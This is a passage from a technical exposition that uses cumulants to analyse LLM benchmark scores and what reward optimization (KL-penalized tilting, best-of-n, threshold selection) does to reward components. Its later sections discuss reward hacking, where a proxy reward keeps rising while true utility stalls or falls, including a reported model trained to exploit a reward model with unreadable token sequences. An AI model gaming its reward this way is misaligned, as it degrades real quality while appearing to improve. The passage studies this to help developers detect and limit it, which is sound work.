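In the example, alpha is (100/99) × (891/915) = 0.984. This equals 900/915, the share of the total's variance that comes from differences in ability between models. Over repeated runs of one model on the same benchmark, the gap and alpha are both zero because the model's ability does not change between runs.

Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, reported an alpha of 0.836 for tasks that reflect the same underlying factor. They note that alpha assumes every item reflects the shared ability equally strongly. McDonald's omega, a related coefficient that allows the strength to differ between items, was 0.821.

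Alpha can overstate reliability when items overlap. Suppose the 100 items are 50 items, each included twice, and a model always gets the same result on both copies. The total's variance rises to 930 and alpha stays at 0.984, but differences in ability account for only 0.968 of the variance.

A high alpha also doesn't prove that the items share a single ability. Suppose half the items depend on one ability and half on another, and the two abilities are independent across models. The variances of the two halves, 232.5 each, add up to the total's variance of 465, so the cumulant check shows no dependence between the halves. Alpha for all 100 items is still 0.96, because the items within each half depend on each other. To test whether two subjects are separate, an analyst should therefore treat their subtotals as the components.

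### How many directions a leaderboard contains

Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, measured how many separate directions of variation benchmarks contain. They covered 22 benchmarks in eight domains, with more than 8,400 model evaluations. They begin with a table of scores for every task and model and subtract each task's average. They then find the table's principal components, which are uncorrelated weighted combinations of the tasks, ordered by variance. If these components have variances λ1, λ2, and so on, the effective dimensionality is

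ED = (λ1 + λ2 + …)² / (λ1² + λ2² + …).

The participation ratio is 1 if one component has all the variance and K if K components share it equally. It equals the square of the sum of the task variances, divided by the sum of the squares of all entries in the covariance matrix. Because this formula squares the covariances, positive and negative ones cannot cancel as they can in the additivity gap.

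The six benchmark scores of 4,576 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard had an effective dimensionality of 1.7, which ranged from about 1.5 to 2.2 in seven subpopulations. BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge in 14 subjects, had a rank correlation of 0.96. Removing MMLU-Pro changed the effective dimensionality by less than 0.02, while removing IFEval, a test of following instructions, changed it by 0.30.

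The measure is too high for individual pass-or-fail items, as the 100-item example illustrates. Its models differ in only one ability, but the effective dimensionality is

24² / (100 × 0.24² + 9,900 × 0.09²) = 6.7.

The excess comes from random variation in each item. In simulations with a known number of abilities, Sha and Zhao found that the measure overestimated the number by a factor of 1.5 to 8. BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, had an effective dimensionality of 29, but only eight of its components were larger than those in shuffled data. When Sha and Zhao split the models into halves, only the largest component was clearly reproducible, and the second was marginally reproducible. The leaderboard's figure of 1.7 uses average scores, which contain much less random variation than scores on single items.

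Effective dimensionality depends only on variances and covariances, so the "independent signals" in the paper's subtitle are uncorrelated directions, which can still be dependent. For example, two graders' votes and their agreement have an effective dimensionality of exactly 3, even though any two of the three determine the third.

### A correlation that changes sign

In Sha and Zhao's data, the correlation between two benchmarks can depend on which models are included. The clearest example is MATH, a test of competition mathematics, and MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories. Their rank correlation was about +0.5 across all 4,576 models but −0.64 among 188 models with publicly available scores on each subtask. Suppose an analyst rescales both sets of ranks to a variance of 1 and adds them. Independent scores would give a total with a variance of 2, but the variance is 3 in the full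 population and 0.72 in the subset.

The law of total cumulance explains how such a reversal can happen. Suppose half of all models are large, and large models average two points more than small ones on each test. Size alone then contributes a covariance of +1. If the covariance among models of the same size is −0.4, the covariance across all models is +0.6.

Sha and Zhao attribute most of the reversal to the subset's different mix of model sizes, but their adjustments suggest that size is not the main reason. Controlling for size lowers the correlation only to +0.32 in the full population and leaves it at −0.63 in the subset. Sha and Zhao also suggest that differences in selection or training style contribute, and the results of Hardy and colleagues make training a plausible cause. After controlling for general ability, they found that models with a chat template, a sign of instruction tuning,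 did better on IFEval and worse on MuSR. This could explain why MuSR correlates negatively with some other tests in a subset where such tuning varies more than general ability does.

### Why factor studies disagree

Factor analysis models each score as a weighted sum of a few unobserved factors plus variation specific to that score. Studies that apply it to language models have found between one and eight factors.

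*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyzed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found a single factor that accounted for 75% of the variance. Maimon and colleagues analyzed 60 models on 44 tasks and found eight factors, which they gave names such as long-document comprehension and domain knowledge.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analyzed the scores of 4,395 models on 19 subtasks of a single benchmark, BBH. The subtasks had an average rank correlation of 0.64. Subtracting the score predicted from each model's size lowered this to 0.48, so size explained part of the dependence but not most of it. In a standard factor model with five factors, the largest factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the subtasks shared.

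Kearns argues that this dominant factor is largely a proxy for size and proposes a model in which size influences the factors directly. In that model, the three largest factors had shares of 41%, 36% and 14%. But the model also transforms the scores to allow for guessing and for the ceiling at 100%. With the transformation but no size variable, the shares were 41%, 37% and 14%. The dominant factor therefore disappeared because of the transformation, not because size was added.

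Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, applied item response theory to 1,000 language models and the 14,042 multiple-choice questions of MMLU, a knowledge test covering 57 subjects. They fitted one ability for STEM subjects and another for the rest. The two abilities had a correlation of 0.965, and the statistical model with both predicted held-out answers better than one with a single ability.

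| Study | Models | Scores | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 benchmarks | One factor |
| Sha and Zhao | 4,576 | 6 benchmarks | Effective dimensionality of 1.7 |
| Paquin and Jain | 1,000 | MMLU items | Two abilities, correlation 0.965 |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 BBH subtasks | Five factors, one dominant before transformation |
| Hardy and colleagues | Over 4,000 | Items from 6 benchmarks | One general and six specific factors |
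| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 tasks | Eight factors |

Part of the disagreement comes from different rules for counting factors. Maimon and colleagues used the Kaiser rule, which keeps every component with more variance than a single standardized task, and also required the factors to cover 85% of the variance. Kearns and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* used parallel analysis, which keeps only components larger than those found in random data of the same size. On BigCodeBench, Sha and Zhao obtained 43 components with the Kaiser rule and nine with parallel analysis. Maimon and colleagues' eight factors changed little when they removed 30% of the models, but some are weak. For example, no task loads above 0.38 on the factor for social and ethical judgment.

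Similar correlations have also led to different conclusions. Paquin and Jain conclude from a correlation of 0.965 that MMLU combines separable abilities, while Sha and Zhao call BBH and MMLU-Pro nearly interchangeable at 0.96. These correlations are not directly comparable, because Paquin and Jain estimate the correlation between underlying abilities, and random error usually lowers the correlation between observed scores. But both conclusions can be correct, because enough data can distinguish a correlation of 0.965 from 1, even though one ability still predicts about 93% of the variance in the other.

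### What third-order gaps could add

Covariances cannot distinguish a general spread of ability from a small group of models that fails many items together. For example, two populations of models could take a 100-item benchmark, again with items independent for any given model. In the even population, half the models pass each item with probability 0.85 and half with probability 0.55. In the uneven population, 90% pass each item with probability 0.75 and 10% with probability 0.25.

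| | Even | Uneven |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate of each item | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Covariance between two items | 0.0225 | 0.0225 |
| Variance of the total | 243.75 | 243.75 |
| Coefficient alpha | 0.923 | 0.923 |
| Gap of order 3 | −267 | −8,999 |
| Skewness of the total | −0.07 | −2.37 |
| Models that fail at least 60 items | 0.1% | 10% |

The two populations have the same covariance matrix, so they have the same effective dimensionality and principal components. In both, pairs of items contribute −267 to the gap of order 3, an amount that depends only on pass rates and covariances. The rest of the gap in the uneven population comes from the joint cumulants of three different items, which are each −0.009 in that population and zero in the even one.

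The sign indicates which kind of subgroup may be present. Negative values can come from a minority of models that fail many items together, perhaps because they cannot produce the required answer format. Positive values can come from a minority that pass many items together, perhaps because the answers were in their training data.

In this example, a histogram of the totals would reveal the weak minority just as well. The joint cumulants are more useful when the minority fails only some of the items, such as those in one language, and its totals are not unusual. An analyst can group the items by language, format or source and compute the gap of order 3 within each group. This avoids estimating a joint cumulant for each of the 161,700 combinations of three items.

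The joint cumulants of three items can also be negative without a distinct subgroup. If ability has a bell-shaped distribution and the items are easy, most pass probabilities lie close to 1 and a few are much lower, which makes the cumulants negative. An analyst should therefore compare the measured cumulants with those predicted by a fitted item response model, and look for groups of items where the two differ greatly.

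None of the six studies in the table of factor results reports a third-order gap. The factor analyses and effective dimensionality use covariances or correlations, which are second-order. Item response models are fitted to individual passes and failures, so they can reflect higher-order dependence, but Paquin and Jain did not report it separately. The Open LLM Leaderboard has enough models to make measuring the gap worthwhile. With 4,576 independent models and a normally distributed total, the standard error of the skewness would be only 0.04, but many of the leaderboard's models are close relatives.

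### Averages and double counting

An average of correlated benchmarks counts their shared variation more than once, as a sum of correlated rewards does. If each leaderboard score has a variance of 1, two uncorrelated scores contribute 2 to the variance of the sum, while two scores with a correlation of 0.96 contribute 3.92, almost the 4 that one score with double weight would contribute.

Whether this is a mistake depends on the purpose of the average. If the average is meant to estimate an ability that all the tests share, including several correlated tests helps because their random errors partly cancel. If it is meant to weight several capabilities equally, BBH and MMLU-Pro together should count about as much as one other test.

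Correlation also affects how well an average represents its parts. Sha and Zhao prove that if two standardized scores have correlation ρ, no average with positive weights can have a correlation above √((1 + ρ)/2) with both. For BBH and MMLU-Pro the limit is 0.99. For MATH and MuSR in the 188-model subset it is 0.42, so any ranking based on those two tests is a poor guide to at least one of them.

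Rankings can be sensitive to the weights even when most scores are positively correlated. When the six leaderboard benchmarks were weighted at random, the model that led under equal weights lost first place in 38% of trials. That model ranked 441st on MATH. Sha and Zhao's results do not fully support their suggestion that a benchmark can be retired without losing information if its correlation with another is above 0.9. Removing MMLU-Pro moved 1,477 models by more than 100 places and dropped the leader to fourth. Among models with at least 30 billion parameters, MMLU-Pro's correlation with BBH was only 0.88.

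Weighting items equally can also waste information. Qu and colleagues point out that a plain average gives an item that separates strong models from weak ones the same weight as an item that barely does. In the two-parameter model, the best summary of a model's results for estimating its ability is a sum that weights each passed item in proportion to its discrimination a. This holds only if the two-parameter model is correct. An item can have high discrimination because it duplicates other items, and weighting it more heavily then makes the double counting worse.

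An average can favor one part because that part has more items. About 78% of MMLU's questions are outside STEM. Paquin and Jain found that 46 of the top 50 models overall were also in the top 50 outside STEM, but only 39 were in the top 50 for STEM. They emphasize the displacement of the other 22% as a practical drawback, but acknowledge that it is weak evidence of a separate ability, because random sets of questions the same size as the STEM set displaced 14%, and sets made up of whole subjects displaced about 22%.

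### Error bars when items come in clusters

The error bar for one model's score should not include differences between models. In the first example, a strong model's total has a standard deviation of 3 over repeated runs, which measures how precise its score is. The standard deviation of 30 across models measures how much the models differ. The square root of the summed item variances across models, 4.9, measures neither the precision of one model's score nor the spread between models.

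The error bar does need to include dependence between items for the same model. Suppose the 100 items consist of five questions on each of 20 passages, and the developer drew the passages from a larger pool. A strong model still passes 90% of questions, but its results on two questions about the same passage have a correlation of 0.4 across passages. With m questions per passage and correlation ρ, the variance of the total is the sum of the item variances times

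1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Here the factor is 1 + 4 × 0.4 = 2.6, so the variance is 23.4 instead of 9 and the standard deviation is 4.8 instead of 3. The 100 questions are only as informative as 38 independent ones.

This dependence comes from the choice of passages, so rerunning the model on the same passages would not reveal it. The analyst has to resample whole passages, just as responses to the same prompt have to be resampled together.

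Miller found that clustering tripled the standard error on the reading test DROP, which has about 16 questions per passage. If every passage had the same number of questions, tripling the standard error would require a correlation of about 0.54 between questions on the same passage.

Clustering also affects studies of what makes items difficult. Paquin and Jain tested whether nine features of a question's text predict difficulty in the same way inside and outside STEM. Allowing for clustering within MMLU's 57 subjects typically raised the standard errors by a factor of 1.65. The test statistic for an overall difference between the two groups fell from 138 to 28, and a stricter test based on resampling gave a p-value of 0.06. Only one feature, the density of named entities, still had a clearly different relationship with difficulty in the two groups.

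Models also come in clusters. Hardy and colleagues note that many leaderboard entries are variants or combinations of a few base models. Paquin and Jain's 1,000 models included 869 distinct versions, from 50 combinations of base family and size. Sha and Zhao resampled their 188 models individually and give a 95% interval from −0.71 to −0.54 for the correlation of −0.64 between MATH and MuSR. If those models were only as informative as 50 unrelated ones, the interval would be roughly −0.78 to −0.43.

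## What optimization does to independent and dependent parts

Training on a reward changes which responses a model gives, and therefore the population over which the component scores vary. Cumulants measured before training predict much of this change, including whether rewarding the total will lower one of the components.

### The ideal policy

The reference policy is the model before reward training. To keep the trained model close to it, developers commonly maximize

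(mean reward) − β × (KL divergence from the reference policy).

The KL divergence is the average, over the trained model's responses, of the logarithm of each response's new probability divided by its old one. For a single prompt, the best policy gives each response the probability

(reference probability) × exp(S/β) / Z, with Z = E[exp(S/β)],

where S is the total reward and E is the mean under the reference policy. Statisticians call this reweighting exponential tilting. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) has a short proof. For any policy, the objective equals β log Z minus β times that policy's KL divergence from the tilted policy. Only the second term depends on the policy, and it is zero only for the tilted policy itself.

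Since log Z is K(1/β), it is a sum of cumulants when β is large enough for the series to converge:

log Z = κ1/β + κ2/(2β²) + κ3/(6β³) + …, with n-th term κn/(n! βⁿ).

The derivatives of K at 1/β, instead of at zero, are the cumulants of the reward after tilting. The mean reward therefore rises by

κ2/β + κ3/(2β²) + κ4/(6β³) + ….

With a strong penalty, the gain is approximately the variance divided by β, as *BRAT* (2026) also derives. The later terms matter when the scores are not normally distributed. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports scores for 8,192 responses to each of four prompts, with skewness between −0.75 and −0.22. The most skewed prompt, a creative-writing task, had an excess kurtosis of 1.19. If β is twice the standard deviation, the predicted gain for normally distributed scores is 0.50 standard deviations. For the creative-writing prompt, including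 the third cumulant lowers this prediction to 0.41, and adding the fourth raises it to 0.43.

Actual training can fall well short of the ideal policy. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, compared several methods on summarization and safety tasks. Policies trained with GRPO, PPO and DPO, three common methods, had much lower reward than the ideal policy at the same KL divergence. Best-of-n, which samples n responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, came close to the ideal policy's reward.

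A developer can also try other values of β without retraining. In decoding-time realignment, Liu and colleagues approximate the policy for a different β by mixing the next-token scores of the reference and trained models.

### Independent components

Let S = V + X, with V and X independent under the reference policy. Because K is additive, log Z is the sum of a term for V and a term for X. The joint distribution is a product, and tilting multiplies it by one factor for V and one for X, so the result is still a product. V and X therefore remain independent, and each has the distribution it would have if the developer had rewarded only that component.

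For the two independent checks with pass rates of 0.5 and 0.2, tilting with β = 1 raises the rates to 0.73 and 0.40. Each rate is the same whether the developer rewards one check or both. The compile-and-test score behaves differently:

| Rewarded, with β = 1 | Compiles | Passes the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Compiling | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| Passing | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| Both | 0.95 | 0.70 |

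Because the points are nested, rewarding either one raises both rates. So each point's rate is higher when the developer rewards both points than if they reward only that one.

An independent component can still reduce how much another component improves, because KL divergences also add over independent components. Suppose V and X are independent and normal, with variances of 1 and 4. V rises by 1/β whether or not the reward includes X, but including X raises the KL divergence from 0.5/β² to 2.5/β². If the developer limits the KL divergence instead of fixing β, including X reduces the gain in V to 1/√5, or about 45%, of its value without X.

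### Dependent components

To find how V changes in general, take the function log E[exp(sV + tS)]. Its derivative with respect to s, at s = 0, is the mean of V after tilting by exp(tS). The coefficients of its series are joint cumulants, so setting t = 1/β gives

change in the mean of V = κ(V, S)/β + κ(V, S, S)/(2β²) + κ(V, S, S, S)/(6β³) + ….

*Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) states the corresponding rule for small steps: as 1/β increases, the mean of V changes at a rate equal to the current covariance between V and the reward. Substituting S = V + X gives

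κ(V, S) = Var(V) + Cov(V, X)
κ(V, S, S) = κ3(V) + 2κ(V, V, X) + κ(V, X, X).

Suppose V and X are jointly normal, with variances of 1 and 4 and a covariance of −1.5. Their joint cumulants beyond the second order are zero, so the first-order term in 1/β gives the exact change in each mean. Training on the sum lowers the mean of V by 0.5/β, since (1 − 1.5)/β = −0.5/β. It raises the mean of X by 2.5/β and the mean of the total by 2/β. A developer who watched only the total would see steady improvement and miss the fall in V.

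To first order, V falls whenever Cov(V, X) is below −Var(V), which is possible only if X has a larger standard deviation than V. Reducing the weight on X can prevent this. For example, if the reward is V + wX, with Var(V) = 1 and Cov(V, X) = −1.5, V changes by (1 − 1.5w)/β, so it rises for any w below 2/3.

Components can affect each other even when the total passes the cumulant check at every order. The total of the two ratings from 1 to 3 has the same distribution as if the ratings were independent, so log Z splits exactly. If they were independent, tilting with β = 1 would raise the mean of each from 2 to 2.58. Instead, the first mean rises to 2.61 and the second to 2.54. The term κ(V, S, S) is 1/9 for the first rating and −1/9 for the second, which cancel in the total.

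### Selection by threshold

Some developers keep only the responses whose total reaches a threshold. Unlike tilting, this makes independent components dependent. Suppose a score is the sum of two independent points, each earned by half of all responses. If the developer keeps responses with a total of at least 1, a response that lacks one point is kept only if it has the other. The three remaining combinations are equally likely, so 2/3 of the kept responses earn each point and 1/3 earn both. The covariance is therefore 1/3 − 4/9 = −1/9.

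Tilting with β = 1.44 also raises both rates to 2/3, but the covariance stays at zero. Responses with no points still occur with probability 1/9.

Best-of-n has a smaller effect of the same kind. Keeping the better of two responses, with ties broken at random, gives the two points a covariance of about −0.035. *Sample, Don't Search* (Faria and Smith, 2025) approximates best-of-n by a tilted policy whose β depends on n, assuming that rewards follow a mixture of normal distributions. With a single normal distribution, the best of 100 responses corresponds to a β of about 0.42 standard deviations.

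Even exact tilting can turn a higher-order dependence into a correlation. The two graders' votes are independent of each other, but their agreement is a third component of the total. Tilting by the total with β = 4 gives the votes a correlation of 0.23.

Pooling prompts can also make parts that are independent on each prompt covary after training. Suppose V and X are independent and normal on each of two prompts, with means of zero. Both have a variance of 1 on the first prompt and 3 on the second. Training with β = 1 raises both means to 1 on the first prompt and 3 on the second, so the covariance over the pooled prompts rises from zero to 1.

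A check made before training may therefore not hold afterward, and a developer should repeat it on the trained model's responses.

### Rewards that add up over a long response

A reward can also be a sum over the tokens of a response. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) studies a simplified model that draws m tokens independently from the same distribution and receives a separate reward for each. Tilting then acts on every token separately, so the ideal policy also draws tokens independently.

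The paper shows that (1/ρ) log E[exp(ρS)] under this policy equals minus a Rényi cross entropy, which compares the policy's probabilities with those of a distribution proportional to exp(S). The paper calls this expression the ρ-th cumulant, but it is the statistic K_a from earlier, with a = ρ, and it combines cumulants of all orders.

They also prove a large deviation principle, which describes how quickly unusual average rewards become rare as responses get longer. For a response of m tokens, the probability that the average reward per token is near r falls roughly like exp(−mJ(r)). Tilting the ideal policy's token distribution until its mean reward is r gives a new distribution, and J(r) is the KL divergence of that distribution from the original. For example, if the ideal policy earns a point on half its tokens, J(0.6) is about 0.020, so the probability of earning points on at least 60%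 of tokens falls by about half for every 34 tokens added.

*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) allows each token to depend on a fixed number of preceding tokens, with a reward that sums over adjacent terms. The ideal policy still generates each token from a limited context, but its transition probabilities change with position. In long responses, these probabilities become nearly constant except near the end. The paper proves a large deviation principle for this case too.

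Dependence between tokens can greatly increase the effect of training. Suppose each token earns 0 or 1 point with equal probability, and has the same score as the previous token with probability 0.9. Scores d tokens apart then have a correlation of 0.8^d. In a long response, the variance of the total is about nine times the sum of the token variances, so with a strong penalty, training raises the total reward about nine times as much as it would if the tokens were independent.

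Both papers show that best-of-n approaches the ideal policy for long responses if n grows exponentially with response length. In the version with memory, the KL divergence per token between best-of-n and the ideal policy goes to zero. Neither result covers a reward model that scores a response as a whole, because that score need not be a sum over tokens.

### Errors with heavy tails

Tilting requires E[exp(S/β)] to be finite, but it can be infinite when scores are unbounded. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines the consequences for imperfect rewards. Its title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In the paper, the proxy reward, which is used in training, is U = V + X, where V is the true utility of a response and X is the error.

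A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward U is heavy-tailed under the reference policy and has a finite mean, some policy has an arbitrarily high mean reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. Such a policy raises the probability that U exceeds a high threshold t to c/t, for any positive constant c, and keeps the relative probabilities above and below t the same. This adds at least about c to the mean. The KL divergence is at most about c/t times −log P(U > t), where P is the probability under the reference policy. Because U is heavy-tailed, −log P(U > t) grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence goes to zero as t increases.

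For example, suppose the probability of exceeding x is 1/x³ for x above 1, and let c = 10. With t = 1,000, the mean rises by about 15 and the KL divergence is 0.15. With t = 1,000,000, the mean still rises by about 15, but the KL divergence is 0.0003.

If V has a light tail, a policy this close to the reference policy can barely change its mean. The proxy reward can then grow without limit while utility stays where it was, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. This part of their argument does not assume that V and X are independent. They prove that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. They consider catastrophic Goodhart likely when developers cap the KL divergence, and note that a bounded reward would prevent it.

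If V and X are independent and have light tails, and V has no upper limit, then the mean of V under the ideal policy grows without limit as β goes to zero. This is because the tilted policy factors into a part for V and a part for X, so V improves as if the developer had rewarded it alone. The argument requires E[exp(V/β)] and E[exp(X/β)] to be finite for every β, which holds for normal tails but not for exponential ones.

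Kwa and colleagues found the same contrast for selection by threshold. If V and X are independent and X has a sufficiently heavier tail than V, the mean of V among the selected responses returns to its original value as the threshold rises, because a very high total almost always comes from a very large error. If instead the tail of X falls faster than every exponential and V has no upper limit, the mean of V grows without limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also found that the tail of the error is critical. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful.

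### Measurements of reward tails

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of the score distributions from two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 responses from a chat model, Llama 2 7B. The Pythia scores and Starling's scores for the chat responses were approximately normal. Starling's scores for the random sequences were ambiguous, with a heavier tail than a normal distribution.

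In a search for sequences that Starling scored unusually highly, the best scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chat model. A policy that produced that sequence 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in mean reward, at a KL divergence of 13.35.

Measurements of newer reward models also suggest light tails on ordinary responses. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) examined the scores that Skywork-Reward-V2 gave to attempts at competition math problems. The distributions were skewed and had several peaks, but the top 20% of scores closely followed a normal curve.

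The tail also depends on which responses are scored. The four distributions of 8,192 responses were skewed toward low scores, but *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) found a long tail toward high scores among single-token responses. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to exploit Skywork-Reward-V2 with token sequences that did not have to be readable (*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*). Under a KL penalty, the upper tail of the reward became heavier than that of a normal distribution. The reward kept rising, while the score from a separate reward model rose and then fell. Measurements on ordinary responses may therefore miss a tail that appears during training.

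Zhang and colleagues propose replacing the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, which more heavily penalizes large increases in a response's probability. In their experiments, the second reward model's score leveled off instead of falling. However, this penalty does not preserve independence. With a Rényi divergence of order 2, the ideal policy weights each response by how far its reward exceeds a cutoff. If the cutoff is zero, the two independent points from the threshold example have a covariance of −1/16 under that policy.

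### Errors that depend on quality

Light tails alone do not guarantee a good outcome. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that independence between utility and error "seems to be violated in practice". A 2023 study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that true utility eventually falls as optimization against a proxy continues. Independence and light tails together would prevent this decline, so Kwa and colleagues think dependence probably explains it, though they could not exclude heavy tails that their search had missed.

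They give an example with light tails and an error that averages zero at every level of utility. V is standard normal. The error is normal with a variance of 4 when V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The covariance is zero, but very high totals almost always come from the noisy range. As the threshold rises, the mean of V among selected responses approaches 1, the top of that range, instead of growing without limit. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but within the noisy range a higher V also makes a high total more likely.)

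A fourth-order joint cumulant, κ(V, V, X, X) = −1.94, is the only sign of the problem early in training. It contributes −0.97/β³ to the change in V, whose first term is 1/β. With β = 2, V rises by 0.40, compared with 0.50 if the error were independent.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) shows that a similar dependence can make best-of-n fail on questions with right and wrong answers. If correct and wrong answers both have normally distributed scores and wrong answers have the larger variance, the highest score eventually belongs to a wrong answer, even if correct answers score higher on average. As n grows, accuracy rises at first and then falls toward zero.

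Reward training has the same problem. Suppose half of all answers are correct, and correct answers score one point higher on average. The scores have a standard deviation of 1 for correct answers and 1.5 for wrong ones. Tilting changes the log odds of a correct answer by 1/β − 0.625/β². As β decreases, accuracy rises to a maximum of 60% at β = 1.25, then falls to 38% at β = 0.5. If V is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the error X = S − V is uncorrelated with V, but κ(V, X, X) is −0.31. *BEACON* (2025) reports that scores from the Nemotron reward model are roughly normal within each group, with different means and variances.

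Dependence can also make heavy tails more harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, consider a heavy-tailed error that tends to be large when the true goal is low. As the threshold on the proxy rises, the mean of the goal falls to zero, its lowest possible value. If this kind of error were independent of the goal, the mean would return to its original value.

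They also conclude that when goal and error are jointly normal, selection still raises the goal even if the two are dependent, provided the goal has a larger variance than the error. The earlier normal example violates this condition, and its mean V falls by about a quarter of a point for each point added to the threshold.

### Estimating the damage, and averaging reward models

Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive a formula that includes the joint cumulants of every order. Tilting by S changes the mean of any other score V by exactly

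Cov(V, exp(S/β)/Z),

with the covariance taken under the reference policy. A developer who has a trusted measure of V can therefore estimate the effect of a reward before training, by scoring the reference policy's responses with both. When they estimated the gain in the reward itself, fewer than 1,000 responses per prompt were usually enough, though small values of β required more.

The weights in their formula grow exponentially with the proxy's error and with 1/β, but the loss from using the proxy does not always grow this way, as they describe it doing. At a fixed β, an independent error causes no loss in V, however large it is. In the normal example with a covariance of −1.5, the loss is 1.5/β, which grows only linearly with 1/β. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) similarly finds that the distortion depends on how the spurious part of a reward varies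 with true quality, and gives an example in which training lowers the rate of acceptable responses.

Averaging several reward models is a common way to reduce their errors. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that if the models are independent draws from the same training process and all rewards are bounded, the result of training on their average approaches the result of training on the process's mean reward. The difference shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n models. Averaging reduces the errors that vary between models but not the errors they share.

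Suppose each model's error is normal with a variance of 4 and is independent of V and of the other models' errors. Averaging four models reduces the error variance to 1. At a fixed KL divergence, the gain in V rises from 45% to 71% of what a perfect reward would achieve. Now suppose each error is instead −1.5V plus independent noise with a variance of 1.75. Each model then has the same variances and covariance as in the earlier example, and averaging reduces only the noise. With many models, the average reward approaches −0.5V, which rewards low quality. V falls by 0.5/β no matter how many models the developer averages.

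A developer can also penalize responses on which the models disagree. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* derives a cautious reward for each response,

−β log E[exp(−r/β)] = κ1 − κ2/(2β) + κ3/(6β²) − …,

where the population is now the set of reward models that score the response. Keeping only the first term gives the average score, and keeping two gives the average minus a variance penalty. As β goes to zero, the full expression approaches the lowest score. Stopping at the variance can be much too cautious. If eight models score a response 1 and two score it 0, the full expression with β = 0.05 gives 0.08, but the first two terms give −0.8, below every model's score. No version of the penalty corrects an error that all the models share, because they do not disagree about it.
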